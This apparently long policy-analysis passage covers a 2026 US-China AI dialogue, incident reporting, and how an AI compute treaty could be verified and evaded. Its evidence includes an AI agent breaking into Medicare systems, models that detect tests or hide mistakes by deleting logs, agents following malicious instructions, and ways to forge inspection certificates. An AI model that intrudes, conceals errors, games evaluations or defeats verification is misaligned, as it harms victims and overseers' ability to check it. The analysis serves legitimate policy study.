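| A dialogue on risks and benefits (September 2026) | Written | Written | Both governments' word |
| A channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Written | Written | Both governments' word |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent expects it | No known confirmation | An American hope |
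| People take part in major military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent's interview | A general call for human control of AI | One side's word |

The military understanding would go further than the 2024 statement because it covers more than nuclear weapons. But Bessent did not define a "major" operation, and a commander who has ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is arguably "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

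The dialogue is part of the trade talks, so it is run by officials who can make a deal, but it is also vulnerable to disputes over tariffs and chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and the trade truce between the two countries expires in January.

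### The November exchange and the incident channel

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report of 21 November, said the two sides had set it for the 27th, but no official account had appeared by 4 December. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the "next exchange" in the American text to mean Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen. On that reading, the two governments kept their promise. But a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published five days after that meeting, still describes the exchange as planned for November. The two leaders may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

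There is no public evidence that the incident channel works either. In mid-November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found nothing in public statements on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

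Suppose an American developer's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers while researching drug prices. The developer would first have to notice, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice its agent's break-in at Medicare. The developer would then have to tell Washington, which American law does not generally require. Finally, Washington would have to decide that the incident was serious enough to report to Beijing, and a break-in at one hospital might not be. The alert system that American negotiators proposed before the September summit was for incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

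A crisis line also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had a line for such calls. A channel used every month for small, routine notices would be easier to trust in an emergency than one reserved for disasters.

### Why the two sides have not agreed on more

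Neither government has accepted a limit on AI development, a common alignment test or inspection by the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and did not want to open American work to China. In Shenzhen he said that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But in his remarks at the Asia-Pacific summit there, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

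The governments also want different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, wants the two countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Beijing also wants the United Nations to play the central role in AI governance and is building its own world AI organisation. Exchanging test methods might suit both governments, since Washington can treat it as technical cooperation and Beijing can treat it as a first step towards common rules.

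Chatham House attributes the deadlock to what each side would lose by agreeing. The United States hosts most of the leading companies and can regulate them at home if it chooses, so it has no incentive to bind them by treaty. China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model parameters and training processes. Both also believe advanced AI could give whoever develops it first an advantage no rival could match, so any delay looks dangerous.

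The American half of this explanation is incomplete. Domestic rules can't restrain a Chinese developer, and Bessent complains about "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use for hacking. If those models worry Washington, it has a reason to want limits that apply to both countries. Secrecy is a problem on the American side too, as Trump's refusal to open American work shows.

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, is more hopeful. It describes growing agreement among governments about four dangers: hacking of critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators can't control. It also describes common ground on testing before release, rapid incident reports, and a computing threshold of about 10²⁶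 to 10²⁷ operations. Its proposed definition of a critical incident includes deception that gets past safeguards and behaviour outside intended limits, and would probably have covered the Medicare break-in.

Much of this convergence is in stated positions rather than practice, and some of it is limited. The American example of testing before release, the June order, is voluntary and covers only hacking. GCSP also concedes that loss of control is the most debated of the four dangers. Both governments can fear a terrorist with a pathogen without giving up anything they want, but a limit on misaligned models would restrict their own companies. The GCSP and Chatham House accounts are compatible because GCSP describes what the governments fear, while Chatham House describes what they will let others check.

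### What inspectors would have to check

Suppose the two governments agreed that any model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations must pass a common alignment test, and that its developer must then wait 60 days before using it to build a successor. Each government would have to find out how many advanced chips the other has, whether any of them are training such a model, whether the tested model is the one in use, and whether the developer waited the full 60 days.

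Chips are the easiest part to check because a large training run needs so many. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. One chip therefore does about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a run of 10²⁷ operations in that time takes about 320,000 chips. Including servers and cooling, the site would draw roughly 450 megawatts. A site that size is visible in satellite images and needs its own large power supply. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would draw about 14 megawatts, as many ordinary data centres do, but would need almost eight years for the same run.

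That margin would shrink. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. If that continued for two years, the hidden site would need only an eighth of the operations to match today's model and could do so in about a year. The threshold would have to keep falling, and small hidden sites would matter more as it fell.

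Inspectors inside a data centre could count chips, read serial numbers and see how the machines are connected. Training a large model needs very fast links among thousands of chips, while serving customers can be done with smaller groups of chips. Reinforcement learning weakens this evidence, because a model spends much of its time during it attempting tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

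To find out what the chips had done, inspectors would need records they could test. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. During training, each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from its parameters that doesn't reveal them.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the training, including the data and saved copies of the model.
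3. Inspectors choose chips at random and collect their fingerprints, which must match the developer's record.
4. They pick stretches of the record and have the developer repeat the training from one saved copy to the next. If the result doesn't match, the record is false.

Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the calculation. If 5 per cent of the stretches were false and inspectors checked 60 at random, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. When detection is that likely, a modest penalty can deter cheating, as in the payoff example. However, inspectors can't require an exact match, because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware, and a cheat could try to keep false results within the margin they allow.

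A fingerprint could also show that the tested model is the one in use, but not that it is aligned. To assess alignment, the inspectors would still depend on tests that a model may detect, and neither government would readily trust a test the other had written.

The 60-day wait is harder to verify than the training run because using a finished model for research takes far fewer chips than training it and looks like any other use. A foreign inspector would need almost as much access as an embedded evaluator.

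### What inspection would give away

A list of data centres with their locations and power supplies could be used to choose targets in a war. If China declared its chips, it would reveal to the United States any that had been smuggled in despite the American export ban, and show how quickly it was replacing Nvidia's products with its own. American cloud companies also serve the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, so a Chinese inspector in some of their data centres could learn something about military computing.

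Training records are riskier to share because they show what data a developer used, in what order, and which methods worked. A competitor would pay a great deal for that information. Anyone who copied the parameters would have the model itself. Testing also carries a military risk, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is a potential weapon, and a thorough test shows how good it is.

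Nuclear inspectors have also needed to check secret technology without revealing it. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on devices that could examine a secret warhead component and show only a green or red light. No treaty has used them. A sealed computing centre could do the same kind of check for AI by repeating a stretch of training and reporting only whether the result matched the original. The United States and China would both have to trust the centre's hardware, and they already distrust each other's chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip contained a hidden tracking or shut-off function, which Nvidia denied.

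| Method | What it can show | What it gives away | State of the technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity data | Large data centres | Little that isn't already visible | In use by researchers and presumably by intelligence agencies |
| Sales and customs records | Roughly how many chips each country has | Suppliers and production | In use, but smuggling distorts the figures |
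| Software that estimates a chip's location | Whether a chip has moved abroad | Where a customer's chips are | Nvidia has built an optional version |
| On-site inspection | Number, type and connection of chips | Cluster design and sensitive sites | Practised for nuclear material, but not for AI |
| Secure chips that certify what software they ran | Whether a particular program or model ran | Little, if the security holds | On sale, but weak against an owner with physical access |
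| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the developer's record is true | Data and methods, unless the site is sealed | A research proposal, without a large-scale trial |

The weakness of secure chips is a serious problem for a treaty, because the inspected country has physical access to its own machines. In October 2025 American researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from secured processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. Someone with these keys can forge the certificates that inspectors would rely on.

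*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a cheat would have to defeat all six. One layer uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower protection. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale training this way, but many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't faced a determined attacker.

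Chatham House's objection about access to parameters and training applies fully only to the later rows of the table. The two governments could start with the first two rows, which would let them compare estimates of each other's computing capacity without entering a building. They would learn nothing about alignment this way, but they would need these estimates as a baseline for any later limit.

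### How China's regulators treat alignment

China already has numerical pass marks for AI models, which American and European law lack. A company normally has to pass a security assessment before it offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public. A technical standard of February 2024 requires the company to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them, and 90 per cent of the answers checked must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

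These marks concern only what a model says. The banned content includes discrimination and violations of privacy, but also threats to state power and anything contrary to "core socialist values". A model could therefore pass and still delete a log entry to hide its mistake. The standard still shows that a regulator can impose a pass mark once it has decided whose intentions count. In China the state makes that decision, and few other governments would accept it.

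Chinese regulators have also begun to address control. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the standards committee TC260 published in September 2025, lists preventing loss of control as one of its principles. GCSP reports that the committee has a separate tier for advanced systems near 10²⁶ operations, and that its standards are moving towards testing for extreme risks before release. The framework is guidance rather than law, and it sets no maximum rate of deception.

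In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri argues that the dialogue with Washington should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's wish to compare testing practices is similar, and both sides could start from rules they already have. For example, American officials could ask how China enforces its pass marks without adopting its political test questions.

### Tang Jie's case for open access

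Some Chinese developers think about safety differently from the American companies that keep their models closed. TechCentral reports that Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers, and that he released the company's latest model for anyone to download.

There is a reasonable case for releasing models openly. More people can look for faults in an open model, defenders get the same tools as attackers, and no government can cut off every user in a day, as Washington did with Fable 5. Open release also lets each country test the other's models without a treaty. In September 2025 the American testing body CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. CAISI could run DeepSeek's models on its own machines, which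 no Chinese institute can do with a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The argument works better for security than for alignment, since a developer can't recall an open model that turns out to deceive its users. Open release also comes after training and internal use, by which time the developer has already run the risks of an untested model.

A strict rule against open frontier models would hurt Chinese developers more than American ones. If Washington proposed one, Beijing could reasonably suspect a commercial motive. Both governments would find it easier to accept a requirement to test models before release, whether open or closed.

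### Contacts between scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a series of private meetings that began in Britain in October 2023. They have brought together leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

Participants at the March 2024 meeting in Beijing agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, take actions to increase its power unduly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. The fifth red line forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other four. This is close to a common definition of unacceptable misalignment, though "consistently" would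 need a numerical threshold before anyone could test for it.

Participants at the Venice meeting in September 2024 called for international research on verification, and those at the Shanghai meeting in July 2025 asked governments to set verifiable red lines. The participants do not represent their governments, but some advise them, and private meetings have contributed to treaties before. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met at the Pugwash conferences from 1957 and discussed how to detect nuclear tests before the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

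That treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow.
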